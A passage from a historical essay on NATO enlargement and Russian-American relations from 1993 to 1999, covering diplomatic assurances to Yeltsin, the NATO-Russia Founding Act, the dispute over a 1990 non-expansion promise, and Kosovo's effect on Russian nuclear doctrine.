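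On 15 September Yeltsin wrote to Clinton and took back most of what he had said in Warsaw. He warned that moderate Russians as well as the opposition would see enlargement as "a sort of neo-isolation of our country". He proposed a security system for the whole of Europe, with official guarantees for the East Europeans in the meantime. He also argued that the spirit of the 1990 treaty "precludes the option of expanding the NATO zone into the East", but he did not write that anyone had promised Gorbachev outright that NATO would not expand.

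The Pentagon also disliked the State Department's timetable, and proposed what became the Partnership for Peace, a programme of joint training and peacekeeping open to every former Communist country, including Russia. The programme let NATO postpone a decision on new members. By 5 October, Christopher faced a choice between having NATO commit to enlargement at its January summit and having it hold out only "the vague possibility". The administration chose the vaguer option, which did not rule out enlargement.

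Before Christopher flew to Moscow, James Collins, the senior American diplomat there, warned him that NATO enlargement was "neuralgic" for the Russians. He said they would regard any policy that let in the Central Europeans and shut Russia out as "neo-containment". When Christopher met Kozyrev on 22 October, Kozyrev asked pointedly whether there would be two or three new members now, and Christopher said no.

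Later that day Christopher saw Yeltsin for 45 minutes at his country house. He said Yeltsin's letter had played "a decisive role" in Clinton's thinking and that the Partnership would be open to all, with no country pushed ahead of the rest. Yeltsin asked whether he was right that all the countries would be on an equal footing and that there would be "a partnership and not a membership". Christopher answered, "Yes that is the case, there would not even be an associate status." Yeltsin called it "a stroke of genius". Christopher added only afterwards that the United States would look at membership in due course, as "a longer term eventuality".

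In his memoirs Christopher suggested that Yeltsin had misunderstood, possibly because he had been drinking. The American record does not support this. Yeltsin asked the right question, and Christopher's answer was accurate about the Partnership but badly misleading about where American policy was heading. Goldgeier (2016), in *Promises Made, Promises Broken?*, agrees that Christopher made no promise, but argues that the episode left Russians with a lasting belief that Washington would pursue its own advantage whatever it told their leaders. In the spring of 1994 Kozyrev was still telling Russian ambassadors that stopping NATO's expansion had been Russia's greatest diplomatic achievement of 1993.

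### From Prague to the "cold peace"

Kozyrev should have known better by then, because Clinton had said publicly in Prague that January that the question was no longer whether NATO would take new members "but when and how". Clinton privately told the Czech president, Vaclav Havel, that the Partnership for Peace was "a track that will lead to NATO membership". He then went to Moscow and told Yeltsin that the Partnership was "the real thing now".

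On 22 September 1994 Richard Holbrooke, the new assistant secretary of state for Europe, told more than thirty officials that the president had given him a mandate to enlarge NATO and that they were there to discuss how. Five days later Clinton received Yeltsin at the White House. According to the record of their private talk, which the National Security Archive (2021) obtained through a lawsuit, Clinton promised no surprises and said that enlargement was "not anti-Russian" and that there was "no imminent timetable". The statement about the timetable was strictly true, since no date had been set. Yeltsin took Clinton's assurances to mean that partnership would come first and that NATO would decide nothing about its future without weighing Russia's interests, as he wrote in a letter two months later.

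On 1 December NATO's foreign ministers announced a study, to be finished in 1995, of how new members would join. Kozyrev had come to Brussels to sign Russia up for the Partnership. He read the communiqué, concluded that "partnership is subsidiary to enlargement", and refused to sign. Clinton wrote to Yeltsin that this was a misunderstanding and that he had kept to "no surprises". Yeltsin replied that he could not agree.

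Four days later, at a Budapest summit of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, Yeltsin attacked the policy in front of Clinton and the other heads of government. He said Europe was "in danger of plunging into a cold peace" and called it a dangerous illusion to think that the world's affairs could be "managed from one single capital". This was the same complaint that Primakov would make with his multipolar policy, more than a year before he replaced Kozyrev as foreign minister.

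The leaders had gathered in Budapest partly to sign a memorandum giving Ukraine security assurances as it surrendered the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. American officials insisted on the word "assurances" because they did not want to give guarantees. Yeltsin had said he was willing to sign guarantees, but Russia broke the memorandum in 2014.

Thomas Pickering, the American ambassador in Moscow, told Washington that Yeltsin's outburst had several causes. Almost every Russian party opposed early enlargement, and tough speeches on the subject were popular. Kozyrev's pride was hurt. The Russians also believed, correctly, that the United States was telling its allies one thing and Moscow another. Pickering wanted Clinton to promise explicitly that NATO would make no decisions before the Russian election of June 1996 and admit no new members before the end of the century. Clinton, furious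 at being criticised in public, wondered aloud whether he should be "more frank with the Russians".

Clinton was not much franker with Yeltsin in December 1994. Vice-President Al Gore visited Yeltsin in hospital and compared Russia and NATO to two spacecraft that have to match speeds before they dock. He promised that expansion would be gradual and that nobody would join in 1995. On 21 December William Perry, the defence secretary, learned that Clinton meant to enlarge NATO quickly after the 1996 elections. Perry had thought the slower route through the Partnership for Peace was still open. Three days later Clinton wrote to Yeltsin that NATO would develop "gradually and openly".

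### The Kremlin talk of May 1995

Kozyrev had learned from all this to ask for written assurances. Over lunch in April 1995, he asked Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, for a letter free of "vague, evasive language". He wanted it to say that NATO would not rush and that the Partnership would be at the centre of its policy for two or three years. Talbott could not offer such a letter because the policy had already changed.

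When Clinton came to Moscow in May, he and Yeltsin finally argued openly about enlargement. Yeltsin said he saw "nothing but humiliation for Russia". He called enlargement a new encirclement and said that accepting it would be "a betrayal on my part of the Russian people". Clinton said he would not speed it up, but told Yeltsin, "don't ask us to slow down either". He described his own difficulty with voters in Wisconsin, Illinois and Ohio, who wanted Poland in NATO. Yeltsin admitted his position for the 1996 election was "not exactly brilliant" and asked Clinton to wait until it was over.

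Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that NATO would only study enlargement until both countries had held their presidential elections, while Russia would tone down its attacks and join the Partnership for Peace. Yeltsin's anger was probably not all for show, since he expressed it in private, where no voters could hear. But he accepted a delay that suited his campaign, and if he had thought enlargement a mortal danger, he would probably have asked for more than a year.

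Clinton broadly kept his side of the bargain, and NATO issued no invitations until July 1997. Gore's promise about 1995 also held. The American assurances with dates proved reliable. The assurances Yeltsin valued most, about partnership, inclusion and an undivided Europe, did not commit anyone to anything specific.

### Helsinki and the Founding Act

By 1997 the Russians wanted a treaty. Before the talks, Dennis Ross, an American diplomat who had worked on German unification, advised in a memo that the Russians thought they had received promises during unification, but that nobody had made them concrete. The Russians were now "taking the lessons of 1991" and trying to apply them, he wrote, as Responsible Statecraft reported when the memo became public in 2024.

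Clinton and Yeltsin met in Helsinki on 21 March 1997. The White House's *Morning Meeting with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997) records Yeltsin saying at the start that enlargement remained a mistake. He would sign an agreement with NATO, he said, "not because I want to but because it is a forced step". He wanted the agreement to be legally binding, and to commit NATO to taking account of Russian concerns before any decision and to not moving nuclear or conventional forces into the new member states. Above all, he wanted no former Soviet republic to join, "especially Ukraine". Yeltsin suggested that Clinton give him this last assurance in an unwritten "gentlemen's agreement", which they would keep secret.

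Clinton refused. There were no secrets, he said, and "a private commitment would be the same as a public one." Congress would find out and pass a resolution against it. The deal would frighten the Baltic states and make the world think that NATO was still organised against Russia, only with a line it would not cross, and that Russia still had an empire, "but it just can't reach as far West". Yeltsin reduced his request to a promise about the near future, then to one about the first waves of new members. Clinton turned down both, refusing to put himself in the position of vetoing any country's membership.

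Clinton was right about the secrecy. According to a State Department cable, Talbott told NATO's ambassadors the next day that the Russians had tried to exclude the former Soviet republics from membership and that Clinton had said no. The refusal was also the most honest thing an American leader had told Yeltsin about NATO since 1993, because Clinton declined to make a promise that he did not expect the American political system to keep.

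Yeltsin was less straightforward. He said that Russia had no "hegemonic claims" on its neighbours, and then that its relations with them, including the Baltic countries, should resemble America's relations within NATO. The Baltic governments did not want such a relationship with Moscow. He was also asking for two presidents to settle the Baltic countries' future without consulting their governments.

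The public outcome was more modest. The summit ended without agreement on enlargement, RFE/RL (1997) reported, though Clinton said NATO had no intention of placing nuclear weapons on new members' territory, and no reason to. In the joint statement (govinfo, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997), Yeltsin worried about a build-up of permanently stationed combat forces near Russia. Clinton replied that the alliance "contemplates nothing of the kind".

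These points went into the NATO-Russia Founding Act, which Yeltsin and the leaders of the 16 NATO states signed in Paris on 27 May. Mendelsohn, writing for the Arms Control Association, explained that NATO had sought the agreement mainly to offset the damage done by its decision to enlarge. The Act created a Permanent Joint Council where Russia could discuss security questions with the allies, but it gave Russia no vote or veto, according to EBSCO's *NATO and Russia Sign Cooperation Pact*.

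The Founding Act was not legally binding either. Yeltsin had dropped that demand in Helsinki after Clinton told him that opponents in the Senate would delay a treaty for two years. British files examined by Declassified UK suggest that the Act's purpose was largely presentational, to help Yeltsin at home. In *The Importance of the Russia-NATO Founding Act in Russian-American Bilateral Relations*, Markaryan takes a harsher Russian view, that a weakened Russia gave formal legitimacy to NATO's further expansion and only postponed the quarrel.

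That judgement leaves out what NATO did with its forces. The passage on combat troops applied only in the "current and foreseeable security environment", yet the alliance stationed no large combat force in the new member states until after Russia had seized Crimea in 2014. The Council was much less successful. Russia suspended its participation less than two years after the signing, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo.

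### Was a promise broken?

The argument about the 1990 assurances became public in 1996. When Primakov took over the foreign ministry that January, he had his staff collect every Western assurance to Gorbachev from the archives, and he used the collection in speeches and memos. In February the State Department sent its European embassies a rebuttal by John Kornblum and John Herbst, who called the Russian claims "specious" and "unfounded". They argued that the 1990 treaty covered only East German territory and set no precedent elsewhere.

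This is a correct reading of the treaty, but Kornblum and Herbst did not address what Baker and other leaders had told Gorbachev in person. The National Security Archive also found that they had wrongly described a statement by the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, as applying only to East Germany. American and British cables from February 1990 show that he was talking about Poland and Hungary as well.

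Kramer (2009), in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia*, makes the strongest case for the American side, because he asks what Gorbachev could have wanted at the time. On 26 January 1990 Gorbachev met ten advisers to discuss Germany. He thought that he could delay unification for years, that a united Germany would be outside NATO, and that the Warsaw Pact would survive. No East European official had yet suggested joining NATO. The Hungarian foreign minister was the first to hint at closer ties, on 20 February, eleven days after Baker's visit. Kramer concludes that Gorbachev could not have sought an assurance about Poland, because the possibility of Poland joining NATO had not occurred to him.

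This explains well why Gorbachev did not ask. Kramer goes on to claim that nobody raised the subject, but the explanation doesn't establish that, and Genscher's remarks count against it. If Kramer is right about Gorbachev's state of mind, though, Baker's "one inch" referred to German territory when he offered it. The American Interest (2018) came to the same conclusion in a reply to the National Security Archive, citing Gorbachev, who told an interviewer in 2014 that NATO expansion "was not discussed at all" in those years.

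Gorbachev's statements are awkward for both sides. In the late 1990s he said the West did make a commitment. In the 2014 interview he added that enlargement was "a violation of the spirit of the statements and assurances" of 1990, a remark that NATO's defenders tend to omit. Its critics tend to leave out the rest of the interview.

The historian Mary Sarotte, who uncovered many of the documents, agreed with Kramer in a 2014 exchange in Foreign Affairs that "no formal pledge against NATO expansion surfaced in 1990", although her work is often cited as proof of a broken promise. She argues that the conversations about Germany went well beyond East German territory, and that the way Washington secured NATO's position left Russia with a lasting grievance. In her account of the Clinton years, the turn away from the Partnership for Peace made each further step in enlargement much more damaging.

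Joshua Shifrinson goes further, arguing that the United States encouraged Gorbachev to expect that a new European structure would absorb NATO while it worked to preserve the alliance and American dominance. He and Kramer debated the evidence in their 2017 *Correspondence*. Herbst, Zelikow and colleagues (2024) were still arguing over Sarotte's book in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, nearly three decades after Herbst co-wrote the State Department's memo.

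Those who say the West broke a promise to Moscow and those who deny it disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither side has found a written commitment not to expand NATO east of Germany, and *NATO enlargement and Russia*, a paper from the NATO side, has good grounds for denying that a binding one ever existed. But Western leaders repeatedly led Gorbachev to expect that his country would have a place in Europe's new security order, and it did not get the place he expected. Whether that counts as breaking a promise depends on how far one leader may rely on another's spoken word. Gorbachev could have asked for a clause in the treaty on German reunification while he still had troops in Germany to bargain with.

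The Russian complaint is stronger about 1993, because Yeltsin raised a specific concern with the American secretary of state and the Americans wrote down the answer.

An article on Just Security, an American law and policy site, calls the supposed promise "a canard". In December 2025 Putin again claimed that the promise was made, but he had not mentioned it during his first seven years as president, which seriously weakens his claim. The article also says that Yeltsin never raised the promise with Clinton. That is too strong, because Yeltsin's letter of September 1993 relied on the spirit of the 1990 settlement.

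### What the Central Europeans wanted

Walesa, Havel and the Hungarian president, Arpad Goncz, lobbied Clinton for NATO enlargement in April 1993, when most of his officials opposed it. Kramer calls the three presidents' governments the driving force behind the policy. The Russian and American records can obscure that role and make enlargement look like something Washington did to Moscow.

When Clinton met the leaders of Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic in January 1994, Walesa told him that Russia had signed many agreements but had not always kept its word: "one hand held a pen; the other a grenade." Walesa had a recent example. Yeltsin had signed a statement in Warsaw that Russia had no objection to Poland joining NATO, then changed his mind within three weeks. Walesa wanted to act while Russia was weak. His foreign minister, Andrzej Olechowski, worried that the Americans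 might be "cutting a deal" with Moscow over spheres of influence.

Havel disagreed with Walesa about Russia and said at once that isolating it was "neither possible nor desirable". But he too insisted that the Partnership had to be a first step to full membership. He told Clinton this mattered because of how Czechs felt, and Clinton agreed.

Events in Russia gave Central Europeans reason to worry. In October 1993 Yeltsin used tanks against his own parliament. That December the party of the ultranationalist Vladimir Zhirinovsky won 23 per cent of the vote. A year later, within days of the Budapest summit, Russian troops entered Chechnya. A Pole might have trusted Yeltsin and still wanted protection from whoever came next. Primakov, who opposed enlargement, conceded in his memoirs that Russians were partly to blame for the Central Europeans' turn to the West.

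Poland's interests also affect how we should judge the Russian grievance. An American promise to keep Poland out of NATO would have reassured Moscow but harmed those interests, without Poland's consent. Clinton spent three years trying to satisfy both countries, but he and Yeltsin could not have found wording that did so.

### Enlargement as a signal

*Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (Kydd, 2001) uses game theory to explain how NATO enlargement could create trust on one side of a border and destroy it on the other. In its model, governments do not know whether others want to cooperate or to exploit them, and they learn by watching what others are prepared to do. NATO required applicants to establish democracy, put their armed forces under civilian control and settle disputes with their neighbours over borders and minorities. A government that wanted peace could meet these conditions much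 more easily than one that hoped to recover lost territory. Hungary signed treaties with Slovakia and Romania confirming borders that many Hungarians resented, which gave its neighbours reason to trust it more.

From outside NATO, Russia's leaders saw an alliance built to resist Moscow growing larger and moving closer. An alliance that wanted only to steady the new democracies might expand this way, but so would one that wanted to dominate Russia. Kydd calls this a dilemma because widening the zone of trust also frightens the states left out of it.

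A small calculation shows how much such a step could reduce trust. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not Kydd's. Suppose a Russian official in 1993 thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States is benign, meaning that it would leave Russia's core interests alone, and a 50 per cent chance that it is expansionist. The official also thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a benign United States would enlarge NATO, since it might want to help the Poles or win votes in Ohio, and a 95 per cent chance that an expansionist one would.

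Now imagine 200 possible worlds, 100 with a benign United States and 100 with an expansionist one. NATO enlarges in 60 of the first group and 95 of the second. Once the official sees it enlarge, only those 155 worlds remain possible, and the United States is benign in 60 of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.30 ÷ 0.775 ≈ 0.39

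The official now puts the probability that the United States is benign at about 39 per cent, down from 50. This drop is meaningful but moderate, and it did not require paranoia.

Suppose instead that an American president tells the official that enlargement is not directed against Russia. This is cheap talk, equally likely in all 200 worlds:

(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.50

The official believes exactly what he believed before. Most of what Clinton told Yeltsin in 1994 was of this kind.

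The official would have learned much more if NATO had not enlarged, because an expansionist state would rarely choose such restraint. Restraint occurs in 40 of the benign worlds and only 5 of the expansionist ones, so the official's belief in American goodwill would have risen to 40 out of 45, or 89 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.6 chance that a benign United States would enlarge NATO. A Russian who understood how hard the Poles were pushing, and how much an American president needed Midwestern voters, might have put that chance at 0.9. Belief in American benevolence would then have fallen only to 49 per cent. Clinton's frankness about Wisconsin was therefore more useful than his talk of partnership, because it gave Yeltsin an innocent explanation for the policy.

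Assurances can also damage trust, which the simple example leaves out. Given what followed, a deceiver would be rather more likely than an honest partner to give the answer Christopher gave in October 1993. Yeltsin could not have known this at the time, but after he heard about Prague and read the communiqué of December 1994, he had reason to trust the earlier conversation less as well.

### Would Russia have behaved differently?

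Lower trust may not have changed what Russia did. Marten (2020), in *NATO enlargement*, tests whether it did by asking how Russia would have acted if NATO had not enlarged. She accepts that Russians disliked enlargement from the start, but she calls Russia's unhappiness "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. She finds no evidence that avoiding or delaying enlargement, with everything else unchanged, would have reconciled Russia to American dominance. She thinks Russia's reaction to its own decline is the more likely cause of the breakdown.

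This counterfactual is only useful if the alternative it imagines was realistic. Yeltsin wanted to make the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe the continent's main security body and reduce NATO to a political role. That was never realistic, because it would have given an unstable Russia a veto over the alliance, and even Kozyrev later said he had known it would not work. Perry's plan to let the Partnership for Peace run for years before NATO admitted new members was a real option, and it had support in the Pentagon until the end of 1994.

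If Perry had prevailed, much would still have gone wrong. The chief of the Soviet general staff had denounced concessions to a hostile NATO in July 1990, before anyone in the West proposed enlarging it. By 1992, 69 per cent of Russians wanted their country to remain a great power even if this harmed relations with the surrounding world. NATO aircraft began striking Bosnian Serb forces in 1994, and Grachev complained that Perry had informed him of the raids without consulting him. He said Russia would have nothing to do with the Partnership while the raids continued.

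Russian officials' assessments also suggest that they did not fear an attack. In November 1993 Primakov's intelligence service warned in a published report that enlargement would force Russia into an expensive reorganisation of its defences, but accepted that NATO did not intend to strike Russia. The military doctrine of the same month put the expansion of alliances ninth on its list of dangers. In early 1997 Primakov told the speaker of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, that Russia did not for the moment see enlargement as a military threat, but that he objected to new dividing lines in Europe. The officials' public and private statements agree, which makes them easier to believe.

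If Russian leaders feared NATO's approach, they should have reacted more strongly to the enlargement of 2004 than they did in 1997. Seven countries joined at once, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had been part of the Soviet Union and which Yeltsin had tried to keep out of NATO at Helsinki. But Putin had said in June 2002 that Baltic membership would be "no tragedy" as long as NATO built no new military infrastructure there. According to the figures Russia reported to other European governments, its troops and equipment in the districts facing NATO fell steeply between 2000 and 2010, then more slowly until 2014.

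Marten argues that enlargement had weakened the alliance, that Moscow knew this, and that Russia did not respond militarily to any perceived threat from Europe until after it took Crimea. She allows one possible exception, the admission of Romania and Bulgaria, because Russia has long worried about its access to the Black Sea. In a summary of her article by the Harriman Institute at Columbia University, she says that nationalists and later Putin's government "manipulated and magnified" Russians' genuine dislike of enlargement for domestic ends. Putin expressed that dislike most famously at Munich in 2007, three years after the Baltic states joined NATO.

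This is good evidence against the claim that enlargement made Russian planners expect an invasion, but weaker evidence that enlargement did little harm. As in the 1990s, Russia could cut its forces without trusting anyone. Putin was also seeking American cooperation after the attacks of September 2001 and had reasons to keep quiet. Marten's condition that everything else stays the same is also hard to meet, because an American government cautious enough to leave NATO alone might have consulted Grachev about Bosnia too.

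The timing of the protests is more revealing than the troop numbers, and it counts against Kristol and Kagan's view that resentment is a response to power. Yeltsin left the White House content in September 1994 but protested in Budapest that December, though the gap in power between the two countries had hardly changed. In between, he had learned that NATO was preparing to admit new members while the United States was still telling him there was no timetable.

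## Kosovo as seen from Moscow

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO on 12 March 1999. Twelve days later, without permission from the UN Security Council, the alliance began bombing Yugoslavia, which had not attacked any NATO member. American officials had been telling the Russians for more than five years that a larger NATO would threaten nobody, and the Russians could now compare that assurance with what NATO was doing in Yugoslavia.

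### The war and its legal basis

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, the larger of Yugoslavia's two remaining republics, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. NATO's *Kosovo Air Campaign (March-June 1999)* traces the conflict to 1989, when Belgrade imposed direct rule on the province. By 1998 Serbian police and the Yugoslav army were fighting an Albanian guerrilla force, the Kosovo Liberation Army, and driving civilians from their villages.

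Russia at first went along with Western pressure on Belgrade. In September 1998 the UN Security Council demanded a ceasefire by 14 votes to none, with only China abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands All Parties End Hostilities and Maintain a Ceasefire* (1998). The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to order enforcement when peace is threatened, but it did not authorise the use of force. Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, agreed to a truce that autumn but then broke it. Early in 1999 he refused a settlement that the Kosovo Albanians had accepted after talks at Rambouillet in France.

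NATO (1999) said it went to war only when "no other alternative was open". It bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, until Milosevic agreed to withdraw his forces from Kosovo. In *The Transformation of Russian Military Doctrine*, Alexei Arbatov, a liberal who was deputy chair of the Russian parliament's defence committee, counts 1,260 aircraft and 35,000 sorties in the campaign, and about 1,500 people killed, two-thirds of them civilians. Almost a million Albanians fled the province. Arbatov stresses that the expulsions escalated only after the bombing began. They did become far worse then, but by Bill Clinton's count Serbian forces had already displaced 250,000 people.

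The UN Charter permits force in self-defence and in enforcement actions that the Security Council has approved. Charney (1999), in *Anticipatory Humanitarian Intervention in Kosovo*, found that neither ground covered NATO's action. The allies never asked the Council to approve the war because they expected Russia and China to veto it. Henkin (1999), in *Kosovo and the Law of Humanitarian Intervention*, explains that a state could lawfully intervene to stop atrocities if the Council agreed, but one permanent member could prevent the Council from agreeing. This problem was central to NATO's case. Russia had voted to call the violence a threat to peace, but its veto would have protected the government mainly responsible.

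The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force* (1999) records that on 26 March twelve members opposed a Russian draft demanding an end to the bombing, and only China and Namibia joined Russia in supporting it. Miller (1999), in *Russia's Move To End Strikes Loses*, lists seven of the twelve from outside NATO, including Brazil, Gabon and Malaysia, and reports that the margin surprised diplomats. Russia was therefore not speaking for the world when it accused NATO of lawlessness. However, the Council did not authorise the bombing by rejecting the draft.

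Western lawyers argued about whether a powerful country could be trusted with this kind of exception. Jules Lobel, an American law professor, used the phrase "benign hegemony" in the title of a 2000 article on Kosovo and the Charter. He argued that strong states' geopolitical interests influence where they intervene, which is a reason not to let them decide alone. Reisman's *Kosovo's Antinomies* (1999) had addressed a related complaint, that the same governments had done nothing in Rwanda. Reisman thought it bizarre to treat that failure as a precedent limiting later rescues, and wrote that nobody who debated Kosovo's legality was "a consistent strict constructionist of the Charter".

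Reisman's reply answers the charge of inconsistency well, and a family hiding from Serbian police would have had little reason to care about NATO's motives. But the reply does not tell a rival government who will decide next time, and the United States left that question open. Wippman (2001) points out in *Kosovo and the Limits of International Law* that Washington offered no specific legal rationale for the war, only a list of circumstances that in its view justified it. American lawyers may have wanted to avoid creating a rule that others could exploit. But by not stating a rule, the United States also avoided limiting itself.

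### What the missing mandate meant to Russia

By Arbatov's figures, Russia's national product had fallen to 2.5 per cent of America's and its defence budget to 2 per cent. The Security Council was the main place where the two countries were still equals. NATO and Russia had renounced any use of force inconsistent with the UN Charter in their Founding Act of 1997. If the United States could go to war despite a Russian veto, or when it expected one, Russia's vote was worth much less.

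The war also removed a premise of the case for enlargement, that NATO was purely defensive and could therefore grow without endangering any country that left its members alone. Once NATO had attacked a country for the way it treated its own citizens, a non-member's safety depended on how the allies judged its internal affairs. Arbatov wrote that countries outside the alliance now had "profound reason to fear" military action based on arbitrary decisions. Russia had its own separatist province, Chechnya, where its army had killed many civilians between 1994 and 1996. Arbatov described "Today Yugoslavia – Tomorrow Russia" as a deeply felt public consensus.

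Arbatov reports that the General Staff, the foreign ministry's crisis groups and closed sessions of parliament seriously discussed a war with NATO for the first time since the mid-1980s. His account of the mood in Moscow is more credible because he was not a nationalist. In the same paper he called the legal basis of Russia's second war in Chechnya flimsy and set out steps for rebuilding cooperation with NATO. But a member of a defence committee also has reasons to dwell on threats.

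In an April 1999 message (Clinton Library, 2026), Clinton assured Yeltsin that none of America's actions in the Balkans were "aimed against Russia". This was true, but it did not address Arbatov's worry about what NATO had shown it was able and willing to do. *The Clinton-Yeltsin Relationship in Their Own Words* (Savranskaya and Sarotte, 2018) quotes Strobe Talbott describing the concerns Washington was prepared to accommodate as "what we deem to be [Russia's] legitimate security concerns". Under Talbott's wording, Washington would decide which Russian interests were legitimate, a question the Pentagon's 1992 draft had left open.

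### From the Atlantic to Pristina

On 23 March Yevgeny Primakov, by then prime minister, was flying to Washington for talks on economic help. Vice-President Gore told him by telephone that the bombing was about to start, and Primakov had his plane turn back over the Atlantic. Clinton called Yeltsin the next morning. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1998), which is misdated, Yeltsin told him that "Primakov is only the first step" and that others might follow, "maybe inadmissible steps".

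In that call Yeltsin talked about relations with the United States and opinion at home. In the legible parts of the record, he did not mention the Charter or the Security Council. He said parliament had been due to ratify the START II nuclear arms treaty on 6 April and now would not. He recalled how hard it had been to turn Russians towards the West, "and now to lose all that". He also proposed that he and Clinton meet to plan a campaign against Milosevic "personally", involving foreign intelligence services. Clinton replied that it would be Yeltsin's decision whether "to let this bully destroy the relationship".

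In public, Russia suspended its work in the joint council with NATO, recalled its military representative and expelled the alliance's officials from Moscow. Sergei Lavrov, its UN ambassador, told the UN Security Council (1999) that Russia was "profoundly outraged". *Russian Nuclear Reaction to the Kosovo Crisis* (1999), by the PIR Center, a Moscow research group, counts three nuclear hints in under three weeks. Yeltsin said on television that there were things Russia could do, but that they would go against its conscience. Unnamed generals spoke of putting tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. On 9 April the speaker of parliament announced that Yeltsin had ordered missiles aimed at the countries bombing Yugoslavia, but the Kremlin denied it. The PIR Center thought all three hints were deliberate, and warned that Moscow might be tempted to make stronger threats because Western governments had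 ignored them.

Yeltsin's actions were much milder. The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1999) records him telling Clinton on 19 April that anti-American feeling was growing "like an avalanche" and that the Communists wanted him to send weapons and troops to Yugoslavia, which he refused to do. That day he had cancelled an order to send seven ships to the area, leaving one reconnaissance vessel, and he promised to supply only food and consumer goods. Russian diplomats also kept negotiating with NATO countries over limits on conventional forces in Europe during the bombing.

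Yeltsin had meanwhile appointed Viktor Chernomyrdin, a former prime minister, as his envoy. Primakov had already tried to mediate and had brought back Milosevic's offer to withdraw some troops if the bombing stopped. Clinton called the offer "unacceptable", as the Pentagon's news service reported in *U.S., NATO Turn Thumbs Down on Milosevic Offer* (1999). Chernomyrdin worked with Talbott and with Martti Ahtisaari, the president of Finland, and in early June he and Ahtisaari persuaded Milosevic to accept NATO's main terms. Yeltsin had wanted UN peacekeepers and had told Clinton that Yugoslavia would never accept a NATO-led force, but he got one that included Russian troops. In return the settlement went back to the Security Council, where Russia's veto, though it had not stopped the war, gave Moscow some say in the peace. The Council put Kosovo under UN administration and reaffirmed Yugoslavia's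 territorial integrity.

Many Russians saw only the concession. In Arbatov's view, Chernomyrdin had done little more than impose NATO's demands on Milosevic. Russians were jubilant when, on the night of 11 June, a column of Russian paratroopers from the peacekeeping force in Bosnia drove to Pristina, Kosovo's capital, and took the airport before NATO's troops got there.

It is unclear who gave the order. Berger (1999), Clinton's national security adviser, described "disarray in Moscow" in his briefing *Telephone Call with Russian President Boris Yeltsin* and passed on a statement by Sergei Stepashin, Primakov's successor, that Yeltsin had not authorised the move. The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1999) records that when Clinton telephoned on 13 June, Yeltsin said he would find "the one in the military who initiated this". Yeltsin also suggested that they meet alone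 on a boat, a submarine or an island, and had to ask for the name of his own general. He may have been hiding the fact that he had given the order himself. If he was telling the truth, part of the Russian army had risked a clash with NATO without its president's consent, and his private assurances to Clinton were less reliable than either man supposed. The two sides settled the matter within days, partly because Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria would not let Russia fly in reinforcements.

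### The change in nuclear policy

The war had a longer effect on Russian military planning. In *Russia's 2000 Military Doctrine*, Sokov compares the official texts from before and after the war. The 1993 doctrine omitted the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but it reserved them for a global war that threatened Russia's existence. In 1996 and 1997, during the argument over NATO enlargement, some specialists proposed tougher language, but the officials drafting a new doctrine rejected it.

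Russia's old policy did not cover a war like the one in Kosovo. NATO had destroyed refineries, bridges and power lines from high altitude, losing almost no aircraft, and had not tried to conquer Yugoslavia. Russia could not match such a campaign with conventional weapons, and a threat to destroy the world in reply to limited air strikes would not be believable. Arbatov adds that planners feared precision strikes could disable Russia's nuclear forces within days or weeks, without ever giving Russia a clear reason to fire them.

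Russia responded to the Kosovo war by turning to the threat of a limited nuclear strike. In April 1999 its Security Council, which advises the president, held its first meeting with Vladimir Putin as secretary and apparently told the military to find ways of deterring a war like the one in Yugoslavia. The armed forces tried out the idea that summer in Zapad-99, their largest exercise since the Soviet collapse, which ended with simulated nuclear strikes against an attacker from the west. Writers in a leading military journal called this "de-escalation", reasoning that an attacker would stop if a limited nuclear strike did it more harm than its hoped-for gains were worth. The doctrine that Putin approved in April 2000 no longer required national survival to be at stake. It allowed nuclear use against large-scale conventional aggression "in situations critical to the national security" of Russia,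 in the translation published with the Arms Control Association's *Russia's Military Doctrine*.

Russian officials denied that they had become more willing to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Denies Lowering Nuclear Threshold* (2000) reported that Sergei Ivanov, Putin's successor at the Security Council, called such claims about the related national security concept "untrue". But the wording had plainly changed. In that security concept, which Putin signed in January 2000, Russia also accused the United States of trying to dominate the world, according to the Associated Press' *Russian Security Doctrine Emphasizes Nuclear Arms*.

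Kosovo was not the only reason Russia came to rely more on nuclear weapons. Its conventional forces were decaying, and nuclear weapons were the cheapest substitute. Sokov infers from the speed of the work that the military had been considering the change for some time. Arbatov cites a law that reserved about 40 per cent of defence investment for strategic nuclear forces as part of Russia's response, but by his own dating parliament passed it on 18 March, six days before the bombing began. The proposals rejected in 1997 are better evidence of Kosovo's effect, because advocates of a broader nuclear role failed to win the argument over NATO enlargement but succeeded after Kosovo. Marten's figures for Russian troops opposite NATO would not show this kind of response. Planners who expected attacks by missiles and aircraft had little use for more tanks on the border, and most of the extra defence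 money for 2000 went to air defence, aircraft and naval weapons.

Arbatov also blames Kosovo for the second Chechen war, which Russia began that autumn. He thinks NATO's campaign ended a taboo on using the army and taught Russian leaders to strike with massive force, control the press and ignore foreign opinion. Russia plausibly copied NATO's methods, but Chechen fighters had invaded the neighbouring republic of Dagestan in August, and Moscow would very probably have hit back without NATO's example.

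### What ordinary Russians thought

The figures on attitudes to the United States come from a polling series that covers the whole period, published in the Levada Center's *International relations estimates of May 2023* (2023).

| Date of poll | Good opinion of the US (%) | Bad opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | 72 | 7 |
| March 1997 | 72 | 18 |
| December 1998 | 67 | 23 |
| March 1999 | 38 | 49 |
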